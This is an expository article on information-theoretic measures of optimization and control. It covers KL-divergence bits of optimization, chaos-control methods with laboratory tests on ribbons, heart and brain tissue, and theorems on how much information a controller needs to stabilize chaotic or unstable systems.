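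Daniel C raises a similar difficulty about entropy. The amount of useful work a physical system can do should not change just because an observer's beliefs about it do. Daniel C therefore measures a state by the length of the shortest program that describes it, which doesn't depend on an observer's probabilities. This may give an objective measure of how orderly a state is, but it doesn't settle what would have happened without the actor, since that depends on causes rather than description length.

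One reader found the theorem trivial, and it is for a single action with a certain result. If every action has probability p in the reference distribution, then whatever the chosen action leads to already had a probability of at least p. The theorem is not trivial when the actor's outputs vary with circumstances, as the aimed nudges do, or when later steps are noisy, as with the child and the marble.

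### Bits without a target

The divergence can be large even when little is achieved. In another reader's example, a program receives a random English word and always replaces it with "0" before a second program compresses the file. This saves at most a few bytes in the compressed file, but the divergence is infinite because "0" is not an English word and so had zero probability in the reference distribution. The measure is also asymmetric. The divergence of the aimed result from the blind one is four bits, but the reverse is infinite because the blind actor often produces outcomes that the aimed actor never does.

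Shifting a distribution without narrowing it can still be optimization. A heater that moves a room from about 8 °C to about 20 °C may leave the temperature just as variable, but if someone wanted the room at 20 °C, the shift is what they were steering for. The reader who set out the theorem's assumptions most carefully doubted that a mere shift should count. If an actor moves a bell curve ten standard deviations to one side, the outcome is as uncertain as before, yet the divergence is about 72 bits. The suggested remedy is to always use a uniform reference distribution, so that only narrowing counts, but that would exclude cases like the heater.

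KL divergence measures the size of a shift, which doesn't depend on what anyone wanted. A dropped match that burns down a forest also produces a very large divergence from a forest without a match. Yudkowsky's count of bits, set out in *Measuring Optimization Power*, includes preferences because it is based on the probability that a random selection would do at least as well. If someone gets the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes, that probability is 2/8, which is two bits. But under this measure, a person who happened to want the forest burnt would still get credit for the match.

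Wentworth has also counted bits in a way that avoids this problem. The actor is given a random goal, and the score is how much an observer can learn about that goal from the outcome. Lighting a fire with a match scores zero if the fire would be the same whatever the person hoped for. In the doubling rule with sixteen equally likely targets, an aimed nudge scores four bits because its result identifies the target, while a blind nudge scores zero. This measure quantifies the third test, on switching targets. It distinguishes steering from influence better than KL divergence does, because KL divergence can include a great deal of change that the actor did not choose.

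### When something else optimizes along the way

Some readers thought that a second optimizer further down the chain could make the number of bits grow. One proposed a process that narrows small sets of states more strongly than large ones, so that a little narrowing beforehand leads to more later. Suppose there are 128 equally likely states, numbered from 1. The process divides the number of any state up to 64 by four and the number of any higher state by two, rounding up. An actor who first confines the system to the lower 64 states has performed one bit of optimization, since half the states remain. After the process runs, 16 states are possible instead of 48, so the actor has reduced the number of possible final states to a third.

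The KL divergence is still one bit, because without the actor the system would have ended up in those 16 states half the time anyway. The example does disprove a different claim, that an actor's narrowing can never grow along a chain, because the entropy gap between the two cases widens from 1 bit to 1.5. The theorem assumes that the later process follows the same rules with or without the actor, so it measures only what the first actor added. A few lines of code that start a powerful process therefore count for few bits.

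### The order of the steps, and the second law

The most technical objection concerned Wentworth's diagram, in which some arrows run from later layers back to earlier ones. A reader pointed out that the proof fails if M₂ comes before M₁, because the probabilities of M₂ given M₁ then depend on what the actor did. The proposed fix was to require everything in each layer to come causally after everything in the previous layer. Wentworth doubted this was necessary, since reversing all the arrows in a chain gives an equivalent description.

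The proof does not work in reverse. Reversing the arrows gives valid descriptions of the actual and reference worlds, but the two no longer share the same probabilities for each step. If the doubling rule is run backwards from step 34 to step 30, a given number at step 34 could have come from any sixteenth of the range in the blind case, but must have come from the target in the aimed case. In that direction, the divergence grows from zero to four bits. Cover (1994), in *Which Processes Satisfy the Second Law?*, gives the same explanation for why his own proof does not work in reverse.

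Cover's theorem and proof are the same as Wentworth's, though Wentworth did not credit him, and Cover lists versions going back to 1959. When a reader noted that the theorem also appears in a standard textbook by Cover and Joy Thomas, Wentworth replied that he had assumed somebody had proved it but hadn't expected to find it on his own bookshelf. The older setting gives the theorem a physical meaning.

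Cover asked which random processes obey the second law of thermodynamics, the law that entropy never decreases. He considered Markov chains, in which the next state depends probabilistically on the present state alone. A chain obeys the law from every starting distribution only if its long-run distribution is uniform. Otherwise, a system that starts out equally likely to be in any state must lose entropy at some point. In every Markov chain, however, the divergence between any two distributions can't grow as the chain runs. In particular, a system's distribution never moves further from its long-run distribution, and in Cover's version, the divergence falls to zero if there is only one long-run distribution.

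The theorem covers the effects of one set of outputs in a world that otherwise runs by fixed rules. A person can tidy the room again, though, and an actor who keeps measuring and acting adds new bits each time. Hayes and colleagues corrected their oscillator on every cycle, so an error in one correction did not have time to double thirty times.

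## Holding a chaotic system on a chosen orbit

In the doubling rule, a later disturbance can easily spoil a nudge aimed thirty steps ahead. An actor who can measure and push again at every step has an easier task, because each correction only has to last until the next one. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) uses this advantage in a general method for holding a chaotic system on a repeating path by making small, timed changes to one adjustable parameter.

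A chaotic system already contains repeating paths. Under the doubling rule, 1/3 goes to 2/3 and 2/3 goes back to 1/3, so a number that starts at exactly 1/3 alternates between the two forever. If the start is off by a millionth, the pattern is gone within twenty steps. Such a path is called an unstable periodic orbit, because the system would repeat it if it started exactly on it but leaves after any small error. A chaotic attractor typically contains infinitely many of these orbits, and the system repeatedly comes close to one, follows it briefly, and leaves.

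### From measurements to a correction

The method doesn't require equations for the system. The experimenter measures a single quantity and describes the system's state by that quantity's present value and its values at equally spaced earlier times. The experimenter records the state only when it crosses a chosen surface. An orbit that repeats after one crossing appears as a single point, called a fixed point, and one that repeats after two crossings appears as a pair of points.

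Lecture notes from the California Institute of Technology, also titled *Controlling Chaos* (2000), explain how to find these points in the data. The experimenter searches the record for a state that first returns to nearly the same place after a certain number of crossings. A least-squares fit to all later passes near that place gives a linear rule for how a small displacement changes from one crossing to the next. The experimenter then alters the parameter slightly and fits again to see how far the fixed point moves. After doing this for several orbits, the experimenter chooses the one that makes the system perform best.

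In the simplest case, the fit shows one direction in which displacements shrink and another in which they grow. Weiss, Garfinkel and colleagues (1994), in *Chaos and Chaos Control in Biology*, compare the fixed point to the centre of a saddle. A ball placed on the centreline, toward the front or back, rolls to the middle, but a ball slightly to one side rolls off toward a stirrup. To keep the ball on the saddle, one can either nudge it back to the centreline or shift the saddle so that the centreline is under the ball, which then rolls to the middle.

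Ott and his colleagues shift the saddle. At each crossing near the fixed point, they change the parameter by

δpₙ = [λᵤ / (λᵤ − 1)] × (δxₙ · fᵤ) / (g · fᵤ).

Here δxₙ is the state's displacement from the fixed point at the nth crossing, and δpₙ is the parameter change applied until the next crossing. The number λᵤ is the factor by which a displacement in the unstable direction grows between crossings. The vector g is the fixed point's shift per unit change in the parameter. The vector fᵤ extracts the unstable part of a displacement, because its product with any displacement along the stable direction is zero.

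The law follows from a short calculation. Write uₙ for the unstable part of the displacement, δxₙ · fᵤ, and G for g · fᵤ. Changing the parameter moves the fixed point by Gδpₙ in the unstable direction, and the system then moves away from the new position instead of the old one:

uₙ₊₁ = Gδpₙ + λᵤ(uₙ − Gδpₙ).

Setting uₙ₊₁ to zero and solving for δpₙ gives the control law. The next state then lies on the stable direction of the original fixed point, so the parameter can return to its normal value while the system approaches that point by itself. In practice, the experimenter has to keep measuring and correcting because of small errors.

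Ott and colleagues tested the method on the Hénon map, a standard example of chaos in two variables:

xₙ₊₁ = A − xₙ² + 0.3yₙ

yₙ₊₁ = xₙ

With A = 1.4, the map is chaotic and has an unstable fixed point at x = y ≈ 0.884. The unstable factor λᵤ is about −1.92, so an error nearly doubles and changes sign at each step. The control law becomes δA = 1.92δx − 0.3δy. Suppose x is 0.01 too high and y is exactly right. Without control, the errors in x over the next four steps are about −0.018, 0.034, −0.067 and 0.124. If the controller raises A by 0.019 for a single step, the error in x falls to 0.0015. A then returns to 1.4, and the error after the next step is about 0.0004.

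### The wait for control, and escapes

The law uses a linear rule that holds only near the fixed point, and the experimenter sets a limit p* on the size of the adjustments. When the rule gives an adjustment larger than p*, the controller leaves the parameter unchanged and waits. A chaotic system eventually comes close to every part of its attractor, so the wait ends, but its length is unpredictable and depends sensitively on the starting state. Sometimes the system comes near enough to trigger an adjustment but still moves away, and the controller waits again.

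To measure the average wait, Ott and colleagues started the Hénon map with A = 1.4 from 128 random points and let it run, typically for 500 steps, until the points had spread over the attractor. They then turned on the control and counted the steps each run took to reach a small circle around the fixed point. They repeated this for many values of p*. The average wait grew as a power of 1/p*, in good agreement with their prediction:

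average wait ∝ (1/p*)^γ, where γ = 1 + ln|λᵤ| / (2 ln(1/|λₛ|)).

The number λₛ is the factor by which errors in the stable direction shrink, about 0.156 here, which makes γ about 1.18. An experimenter who allows adjustments only a tenth as large therefore has to wait about 15 times as long. Ott and colleagues attribute the scatter of the measured waits around the predicted line to the attractor's fractal structure.

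The exponent is greater than 1 because the system has to be close to the fixed point in both directions. The tolerance in the unstable direction is proportional to p*. For an error s in the stable direction, the linear rule leaves out a term proportional to s². This term has to stay within the same tolerance, so the allowed range of s shrinks only as the square root of p*, which adds a smaller amount to the exponent.

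Noise can push the system off the chosen orbit again. In a second test, with A = 1.29 and p* = 0.2, Ott and colleagues added random Gaussian disturbances to both variables at every step and ran the map for 1,500 steps, once at a noise level of 0.035 and once at 0.038. Both times the system stayed near the fixed point for long stretches, with occasional bursts away from it. The bursts were less frequent at the lower noise level.

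Such a small increase in noise matters because only rare, large disturbances cause an escape. Under the linear rule, a disturbance has to exceed about 3.1 standard deviations to cause one at the lower noise level, and about 2.8 at the higher level. Gaussian disturbances this large occur about once in 460 steps and once in 210 steps, respectively, so a 9 percent increase in noise more than doubles the escape rate. After each escape, the controller has to wait for the system to come back.

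### Many orbits to choose from

Ott and colleagues argued that chaos, which engineers had usually regarded as something to avoid, can be a great advantage. In a stable system, a small adjustment has a small effect. With A = 0.2, the Hénon map settles at x = 0.218, and raising A to 0.22 only moves it to 0.235. With A = 1.4, the map is chaotic, and adjustments of a few hundredths can hold it at 0.884 or make it alternate between 1.366 and −0.666. There are longer orbits as well. One chaotic device could therefore do several jobs that would otherwise need separate devices. Ott and colleagues also speculated that the brain may rely on chaos for this kind of flexibility.

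Small adjustments can hold a system only on an orbit it already has. Holding the Hénon map at x = 0.5, for example, would require changing A by 0.8, to 0.6, which amounts to rebuilding the system. *The control of chaos* (Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues, 2000) reviews later methods that can also hold a system on a chosen path that never repeats, but those paths too are already part of the attractor.

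Chaos provides the range of orbits and guarantees that the system will eventually pass near the chosen one, but a controller has to keep it there. The Caltech *Controlling Chaos* notes point out that this is an ordinary linear control problem, of a kind engineers had studied for decades, and that once the system is near the orbit, whether it is chaotic is of secondary importance. The same mathematics would balance a broomstick on a hand.

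### A ribbon and a rabbit heart

The first laboratory demonstration followed within months. *Controlling Cardiac Chaos* (Garfinkel et al., 1992) credits it to William Ditto, S. N. Rauseo and Mark Spano, who controlled the chaotic vibrations of a magnetoelastic ribbon, a metal strip whose stiffness depends on the surrounding magnetic field. They had no equations for the ribbon's motion, but with small changes to one parameter they could hold it on an orbit that repeated every cycle or one that repeated every two cycles, and switch between them at will. Other groups soon controlled an electronic circuit and lasers.

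Garfinkel, Spano, Ditto and the cardiologist James Weiss then tried the method on living tissue. They kept part of the wall between a rabbit heart's ventricles alive in a chamber and gave it ouabain, a drug toxic to the heart in high doses, sometimes with adrenaline. The tissue began to beat by itself at a steady rate, then usually in repeating patterns of two or more intervals. In about 85 percent of preparations it ended up beating irregularly. The irregular beating lasted at most a few minutes before the tissue stopped for good, so the controller had to learn quickly.

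The computer plotted each interval between beats against the one before it and spent between 5 and 60 seconds locating a fixed point and its stable and unstable directions. The researchers knew of no parameter of the whole tissue that they could change fast enough to move the fixed point, so they changed the timing of individual beats instead. When the system came near the fixed point, the computer predicted the next beat and triggered it early with an electric pulse, timed to put the next pair of intervals on the stable direction. Because a pulse can't delay a beat, the computer could shorten an interval but not lengthen it.

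The method turned irregular beating into a repeating pattern in 8 of 11 runs. The computer stimulated no more than one beat in three on average, so it wasn't simply setting the pace. The beating became irregular again when the control stopped. Pulses at a fixed rate of 75 per minute, close to the average rate during control, never restored a regular rhythm and often made the irregularity worse. In one run, the researchers kept sending pulses but deliberately used the wrong constant in the control law, and the pattern quickly broke down.

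The control was still imprecise. The researchers aimed for a fixed point, where every interval would be the same, but never reached it. The pulses put the system near the stable direction but not exactly on it, so the beats usually repeated in groups of three. Even that description is approximate. Garfinkel and colleagues described three sample recordings as showing a three-beat rhythm, but the same four researchers, writing later as Weiss and colleagues, described them as repeating after three, four and two beats.

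The interventions were also not small in the sense that Ott and colleagues intended, since each pulse forces an entire heartbeat. Only the timing of the pulses came from the analysis of the chaos. In two runs the control also slowed the average heart rate, although it could only shorten the intervals between beats. Very long intervals tended to precede very short ones, so removing the long ones removed the short ones too.

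Weiss and colleagues hoped that a "smart pacemaker" might eventually treat fibrillation, the uncoordinated contraction of heart muscle. They named two obstacles. Fibrillation varies across the heart, unlike a single series of intervals, and doctors would still need a way to end the arrhythmia after making it regular.

### Brain tissue, and control without chaos

In 1994 Steven Schiff and colleagues, again including Spano and Ditto, applied the same technique to slices of rat hippocampus, a part of the brain often involved in epilepsy. A potassium-rich bath made the neurons fire in irregular bursts. Electric pulses timed by the control law made the bursts more regular, while reversing the procedure to push the system away from the fixed point made them less regular. Schiff and colleagues suggested that such techniques might one day be useful against epilepsy, since seizures typically involve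 too much regularity.

They also concluded that the slices were chaotic, because the intervals between bursts repeatedly approached an apparent fixed point along one direction and left along another, in steps that grew exponentially. Christini and Collins (1995), in *Controlling Neuronal Noise Using Chaos Control*, showed that a system without chaos can meet this standard. They simulated a neuron that fires every 0.761 seconds and added random noise, which varied the intervals slightly. The model has no unstable fixed point, yet its output contained sequences that looked exactly like visits to one.

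To check that these sequences were coincidences, Christini and Collins generated ten series of 5,000 intervals and made ten randomly shuffled copies of each. Shuffling destroys any rule that links one interval to the next, but apparent fixed points were about as common in the copies as in the originals. The researchers then applied the control technique to the model neuron and to a list of independent random numbers with a mean of 0.761 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.02. Both gave results similar to those from the brain slices, even though earlier numbers in the random list don't help predict later ones.

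The technique worked on random numbers because it mostly removed long intervals. Demand pacing, a standard method in which a pacemaker fires whenever too long passes without a heartbeat, does the same without any theory of chaos. If the pacemaker fires after at most 0.761 seconds, the standard deviation of those random intervals falls from 0.020 to about 0.012 seconds, even though there is no orbit to hold. Making a system more regular is therefore not evidence that it was chaotic. Christini and Collins also concluded, more hopefully, that if the technique works on noise, doctors may not need to settle whether tissue is chaotic before using it.

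The objection is less damaging to the other experiments. The heart researchers identified chaos by much the same signs as Schiff and colleagues, so their diagnosis is also open to doubt, but cutting long intervals short doesn't readily explain why control failed when the pulses were calculated with the wrong constant. The doubling patterns that appeared before the irregular stage also suggest a deterministic process. The ribbon experiment is the hardest to explain away, because the experimenters adjusted a parameter slightly instead of forcing the next event, and could choose between two orbits.

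Slutzky, Cvitanovic and Mogul (2003), in *Manipulating Epileptiform Bursting in the Rat Hippocampus Using Chaos Control*, later tried the technique on brain slices. They first tested their version on a noiseless Hénon map, where it had to intervene at about one step in nine, or one in eighteen when the program continually updated its estimate of the fixed point. In the brain slices they found signs of real orbits, lasting some 6 to 12 bursts, but control required frequent pulses and was tight only for short stretches. The fixed points seemed to drift as the tissue changed, and random variation was high.

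Slutzky and colleagues also varied how far the system could stray before the program sent a pulse. The timing of triggered bursts varied by a few milliseconds. When the tolerance was set below that, at 2 milliseconds, the program stimulated almost every burst, which made it demand pacing. The resulting plots looked much like those of Schiff and colleagues, which didn't distinguish natural bursts from triggered ones. Slutzky and colleagues therefore suggested that the 1994 program might have been stimulating constantly.

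They then tested whether the fixed points were real by forcing the system, in slices from 11 rats, onto 102 of them and onto arbitrary points nearby for comparison. By the next burst, the system had typically shifted by 0.26 seconds from the estimated fixed points and 0.40 seconds from the arbitrary ones. This supports the existence of the orbits, but not conclusively, because the difference was significant only when the arbitrary interval was shorter than the fixed one. Tissue that has to fire early may need longer to recover, which could also explain the difference.

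### Steering by repeated measurement

A controller that holds the Hénon map at 0.884 passes all four tests of steering, unlike the butterfly or the single aimed nudge. Someone chose a small target in advance, and the system reaches it from almost any starting point on the attractor. If noise pushes the system away from the target, the controller waits for it to return and then holds it there again, whereas nothing corrected the single nudge.

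The repeated measurements make the difference, not the adjustments themselves. Suppose someone records every change in A during a successful run and replays the list on a second copy of the map, which starts a millionth away from the first. Both copies receive identical adjustments, but the gap between them grows by a factor of about 1.92 at each step. After 18 steps it is more than a tenth, and the second copy is leaving the orbit. To hold it there, the controller would have to look at the second copy. (The growth factor also determines how many bits each look has to supply.)

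Ditto, Rauseo and Spano passed the third test, on switching targets, when they moved the ribbon from one orbit to another. They could choose only orbits the ribbon already had. With the basic method, each switch may involve a new wait, although other methods can bring a system to a chosen state more quickly.

On the fourth test, the length of the wait indicates how unlikely the outcome would be without control. If the system takes 1,000 steps on average to enter the small region where the controller can hold it, an uncontrolled system is in that region only about one step in 1,000. Under control, the system can stay there until a large enough disturbance pushes it out.

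The dispute over brain tissue matters less for these tests than for biology. A demand pacemaker that keeps random intervals below a chosen limit also counts as steering, since it works despite the noise and a different limit would give a different result. It needs only a clock that restarts at each beat, because each pulse is strong enough to force the outcome. The ribbon's controller made much weaker interventions and needed the ribbon's position to time them.

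## How much a controller must measure to hold a chaotic system

The controllers in the laboratory experiments had to keep measuring because errors in a chaotic system grow again after every correction. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Touchette and Lloyd worked out how much such measurements can achieve. They called a controller blind if it acts without regard to the system's present state, as a handbrake does. A sighted controller chooses its actions according to measurements. For each bit of information it gathers, it can remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what blind control could remove.

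### What a measurement is worth

The theorem measures uncertainty by entropy:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Here p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x. If 16 states are equally likely, the entropy is four bits, and four yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the state. If the state is certain, the entropy is zero.

Let X be the state before the controller acts, X′ the state afterwards, and C the action. The theorem is

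H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X; C).

The left side is the entropy the controller removes. B is the most entropy that any blind controller with the same actions could remove, and I(X; C) is the mutual information between the state and the action.

The simplest example is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a controller that can either flip it or leave it alone. A blind controller cannot reduce the bit's entropy, because a flipped random bit is still random, so B is zero. A sighted controller that flips the bit only when it is 1 always ends with 0. It gathers one bit of information and removes one bit of entropy, the most the theorem allows. The aimed nudge in the doubling rule also reaches this limit, since the actor reads four digits and removes four bits of uncertainty about where the result will fall.

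Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), gave a short proof. Consider all the occasions on which a sighted controller chooses a particular action c. On those occasions it does exactly what a blind controller that always chooses c would do, although it meets a different mix of states. It therefore removes at most B:

H(X | c) − H(X′ | c) ≤ B.

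Averaging over the actions gives H(X | C) − H(X′ | C) ≤ B. Someone who doesn't know which action the controller took is at least as uncertain about the final state as someone who does, so H(X′) is at least H(X′ | C). Therefore

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + H(X) − H(X | C),

and H(X) − H(X | C) is the mutual information.

The theorem sets an upper limit, and a controller can fall short of it by using its information badly. Suppose an object's position and a sensor's error both follow bell curves centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. A reading then provides half a bit of information about the position. If the controller moves the object back by the full reading, the variation stays the same, because an equally large error replaces the original variation. If it moves the object back by half the reading, it removes half a bit of uncertainty, the maximum.

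A controller can also reduce entropy without reaching its target. If the sensor in the flipping example is wrong every time, the controller flips each 0 and leaves each 1, so the bit always ends at 1. The controller again removes a full bit of entropy but misses its target every time. Touchette and Lloyd describe the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite of control, and say that control requires more.

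### Guessing a five-bit string

Dovetail Research, a group that studies the theory of agents, explains the theorem with a game. A computer secretly picks one of the 32 five-digit binary strings, all equally likely, and the player enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player tries to make the output as predictable as possible.

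A player who sees nothing should always enter the same string, such as 11111. The output is then 00000 in 2 of 32 cases, and its entropy is 4.94 bits instead of 5. A player who sees some of the digits can copy them and fill in the rest with ones.

| Digits seen | Entropy of the output (bits) | Entropy removed (bits) | Theorem's limit (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 2 |
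| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 3 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

Even a blind player has a limit of one bit, because B allows for any starting distribution. If the computer picked only between 00000 and 11111, a player who always entered 11111 would get 00000 every time and remove one bit.

The fifth digit removes 2.83 bits by itself. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the total removed, not the contribution of each further digit. Partial knowledge helps little in this game because a nearly correct guess has no effect.

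An observer can also use the theorem to infer from the results how much a player must have seen. If the output has lost 2.17 bits of entropy, the player had at least 1.17 bits of information. This bound is weak, since the player actually had four bits, but the observer can improve it by changing the starting distribution. When the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the same player always guesses correctly and removes all four bits of entropy, so the player must have had at least three bits of information.

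The theorem is true only if B is the largest entropy reduction a blind player can achieve from any starting distribution. In a harsher version of the game, a wrong guess makes the computer output a random string other than 00000. Suppose the computer picks its starting string from four equally likely ones. A player who sees the whole string removes two bits of entropy, using two bits of information. The best blind player guesses wrong three times out of four, and on average the entropy rises by about 2.5 bits. Setting B to −2.5 would make the theorem inconsistent with the sighted player's result. The correct value is zero, which a blind player achieves when there is only one possible string. Touchette and Lloyd did not spell out in 2000 that B must cover every starting distribution, but they did in 2004.

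### Blind and sighted control of the logistic map

Touchette and Lloyd applied the theorem to the logistic map, a standard example of chaos in one variable:

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ(1 − xₙ).

The number x stays between 0 and 1 as long as r is between 0 and 4. At r = 4 the map is chaotic, with a Lyapunov exponent of one bit per step, and it has an unstable fixed point at x = 0.75. The controller uses the method of Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, changing r slightly whenever x is close to the fixed point. The map is chaotic at every value of r the controller can set.

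Suppose the controller knows only that x lies in an interval 0.01 wide around 0.75. One step later the interval is about 0.02 wide. Changing r moves the interval up or down but hardly affects its width, so the width keeps doubling whatever a blind controller does, and after seven steps x could be almost anywhere. Touchette and Lloyd write that such a controller "merely acts as a perturbation to the system". At best it can choose the value of r with the smallest exponent, λ, but the entropy still rises by λ bits per step, so B is −λ.

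To hold x in place, a controller has to stop the entropy from rising, so the left side of the theorem must be at least zero. This requires

I(X; C) ≥ λ.

At r = 4 the controller needs about one bit per step. Suppose x is between 0.745 and 0.755, and a sensor reports only whether it is above or below 0.75. Each half of this interval is 0.005 wide, and one step stretches it to about 0.01. The map also reverses the order of points near 0.75, so the lower half would land between about 0.75 and 0.76. If x is in the lower half, the controller lowers r by about 0.027, so that x lands between about 0.745 and 0.755 instead. If x is in the upper half, the controller raises r by the same amount. (Near 0.75, r can exceed 4 for a step without driving x out of range.) In both cases the interval is again about 0.01 wide, so the controller needs a new reading for the next step.

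A finer sensor lets the controller hold x in a narrower interval, but the controller still needs the same number of bits per step. If the sensor locates x to within a width w, the controller can at best hold x within a width of 2^λ w, which is 2w at r = 4.

In 2004 Touchette and Lloyd tested this limit by simulating about 10,000 controlled trajectories at each of four values of r between 3.595 and 3.929, where the exponent ranges from 0.25 to 0.79 bits per step. Before control, the entropy of a tightly packed group of trajectories rose linearly and then levelled off, because the points had spread over nearly the whole range. Once control began, the points converged on the target exponentially fast and the entropy stayed low. In a sample trajectory, the instability returned as soon as control stopped.

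With a sensor that reported which small interval x was in, the controller held x in a range only slightly wider than the predicted minimum. It did worse with a sensor whose errors followed a bell curve. At the values of r that Touchette and Lloyd simulated, the variance of x was well above the theorem's minimum, which at r = 4 would be three times the variance of the sensor's error. They attributed this to overlap between readings. Different states can give the same reading and the same state can give different readings, so the controller's own corrections add some randomness.

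### The data-rate theorem

Control engineers reached a similar result when they asked what data rate a controller needs to stabilize a system if the sensor sends its readings over a slow link, as from an underwater vehicle. In the early 2000s, Nair and Evans, and Tatikonda and Mitter, proved versions of the data-rate theorem. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) reviews them. For a linear system without noise, the minimum rate in bits per step is the sum of log₂|a| over the unstable directions, where a is the factor by which errors in each direction grow at each step.

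The simplest unstable example is

xₙ₊₁ = 2xₙ + uₙ,

where u is the controller's correction. Suppose x starts somewhere between −1 and 1. Without a correction, it could be anywhere from −2 to 2 after one step. If the controller learns the sign of x, it can set u to −1 when x is positive and to 1 when x is negative, so x stays between −1 and 1. One bit per step is therefore enough.

*Control of chaos with minimal information transfer* (Kawan, 2020) explains by counting why fewer bits are not enough. A controller that has received n bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ situations, so it can produce at most 2ⁿ different sequences of corrections. In the example, each sequence of corrections over k steps works only for starting points in an interval that covers 1/2ᵏ of the original range, because points that start further apart than that end up too far apart. The controller therefore needs at least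 2ᵏ sequences to cover the whole range, which takes k bits.

Exactly one bit per step is too little if there is any noise. If each step also adds a random disturbance of up to 0.01, the possible range of x grows by 0.01 on each side every time, and the controller eventually loses x. In *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) proved that when errors grow by a factor a at each step and the sensor picks each message from a fixed list, the list must have ⌊a⌋ + 1 entries, where ⌊a⌋ is a rounded down. In the example a is 2, so the sensor needs three messages, and with three the controller can keep x within 0.03 of zero. Nair and Evans had shown that log₂ a bits per step are enough on average if the sensor may send longer messages when something unusual happens.

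For any factor below 2, two possible messages are enough, even when the noise has no upper limit. In the scheme of Kostina and colleagues, the sensor normally reports the sign of x, but at scheduled times it reports whether x is within the expected range. If a large disturbance has pushed x out of that range, the controller stops correcting and tests exponentially larger ranges until one contains x. Then it goes back to using the sign.

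In the Hénon map, errors near the fixed point grow by a factor of about 1.92 per step, so a controller must measure about 0.94 bits per step to hold the state there. A controller that measured only one bit per step, which side of the stable direction the state was on, could therefore hold it there if the disturbances were small. However, errors could build up to about 25 times the size of a single disturbance.

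### Why the two results give the same number

Both theorems compare how fast the system spreads out the possible states with how fast the controller gains information about the state. In x → 2x + u, doubling adds one bit of entropy per step, and a correction leaves the entropy unchanged because it shifts all the possible states equally. B is therefore −1, and a controller needs at least one bit per step. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem gives only this minimum, for a single step, but it applies to systems of any kind. The data-rate theorem also shows that the minimum is enough in the long run, at least for linear systems.

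For the logistic map at r = 4, both measures give one bit. They disagree at other values of r because Touchette and Lloyd used the Lyapunov exponent, which is an average over the whole attractor, whereas a controlled trajectory stays near the fixed point. Errors near that point grow by a factor of r − 2 at each step. At r = 3.595, the Lyapunov exponent is 0.25 bits, but the growth factor near the fixed point is 1.595, which requires 0.67 bits. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* gives the growth near the fixed point as the right measure for holding a system at such a point.

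The average also doesn't strictly follow from their theorem. B should cover every starting distribution, and the logistic map shrinks some intervals. At r = 4, the interval from 0.495 to 0.505 shrinks to a hundredth of its width in one step. If the system started there, a blind controller would remove a great deal of entropy, so B would be large and the theorem would require no information.

Counting only starting distributions inside the small region where the controller operates repairs the argument. The proof still works, because learning more about x can't place it outside that region. B then becomes approximately −log₂(r − 2), and the two theorems agree for all four values of r that Touchette and Lloyd simulated. The correction may also explain why x always varied somewhat more in their simulations than they predicted. They attributed the difference to their approximations, including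 the assumption that a single exponent applied throughout.

The amount of information a controller needs also depends on its target. Kawan considers controllers that only have to keep a chaotic system inside a given set of states. Such a controller can ignore instability that moves the state around within the set and has to counteract only the part that would carry the state out. At r = 4, keeping x between 0 and 1 takes no information, because the map does this by itself, while keeping x within 0.005 of 0.75 takes about one bit per step. The one-bit figure is therefore specific to that target, and a less demanding target may require less.

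A controller might try to avoid measuring the system by starting from a known state and recording every later disturbance. In *Chaos for Liouville probability densities*, Schack and Caves proved that, for a large class of chaotic systems that conserve energy, the information needed about the disturbances grows exponentially compared with the entropy it removes. After a while, a chaotic system develops such fine structure that even a weak disturbance could have altered it in an enormous number of ways, and the record has to show which of them occurred. Direct measurement avoids this problem because the controller doesn't need to know how the system reached its present state.

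### From low entropy to a goal

Entropy measures only how spread out the outcomes are, and some goals don't call for a narrow spread. For example, a poker player who always raises with a certain hand is easy to beat, so good play requires a particular mixture of raising, calling and folding. In 2026 a research fellow at Dovetail proved a version of the theorem for controllers that aim at a goal distribution, meaning a chosen probability for each outcome. In this version, the controller's error is the KL divergence of the goal distribution from the actual one, averaged over the circumstances in which the controller acts.

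In the fellow's example, a person has to go out in a place where it rains on half of all days. They can go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay at home, and they succeed only if they go out suitably equipped for the weather. If they succeed 99 percent of the time, it seems obvious that they know something about the weather, but Touchette and Lloyd's theorem can't establish this. A blind person who always stays at home fails every day, and this constant outcome removes the full bit of entropy in the weather. The successful person removes only 0.92 bits because they sometimes fail. B is therefore larger than the entropy the successful person removes, so the theorem is consistent with that person having no information.

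A person who stays at home gets no credit under the new theorem, because staying at home never achieves the goal. The best blind strategy is to toss a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, which succeeds half the time in either kind of weather and misses the goal by one bit. A person who succeeds 99 percent of the time misses by only 0.015 bits. Under the theorem, a controller needs at least as much information as the difference between these two figures, minus a correction term. Even with the correction, the result shows that the person who succeeds 99 percent of the time has information about the weather.

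If the person succeeds every time, the correction disappears and the proof is short. It compares the person with a blind copy, who takes each action as often as the person does but without looking outside. Averaged over the weather, the divergence between their actions equals the mutual information between the weather and the person's actions. Their outcomes can't diverge more than their actions do, just as bits of optimization can't grow with distance. The copy therefore misses the goal by no more than the mutual information. Every blind strategy misses by at least one bit, so the person must have at least one bit of information about the weather.

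Replacing entropy with expected utility is a simpler change, but it makes Touchette and Lloyd's theorem useless. A reader discussing the Dovetail exposition gave the example of someone trying to open a lock with an unknown password. B covers every starting distribution, including one in which the password is certain to be "swordfish", and a person who blindly enters "swordfish" then always succeeds. The theorem would only show that nobody can do better than someone who happens to know the password. The 2026 theorem avoids this problem by comparing controllers in the same circumstances.

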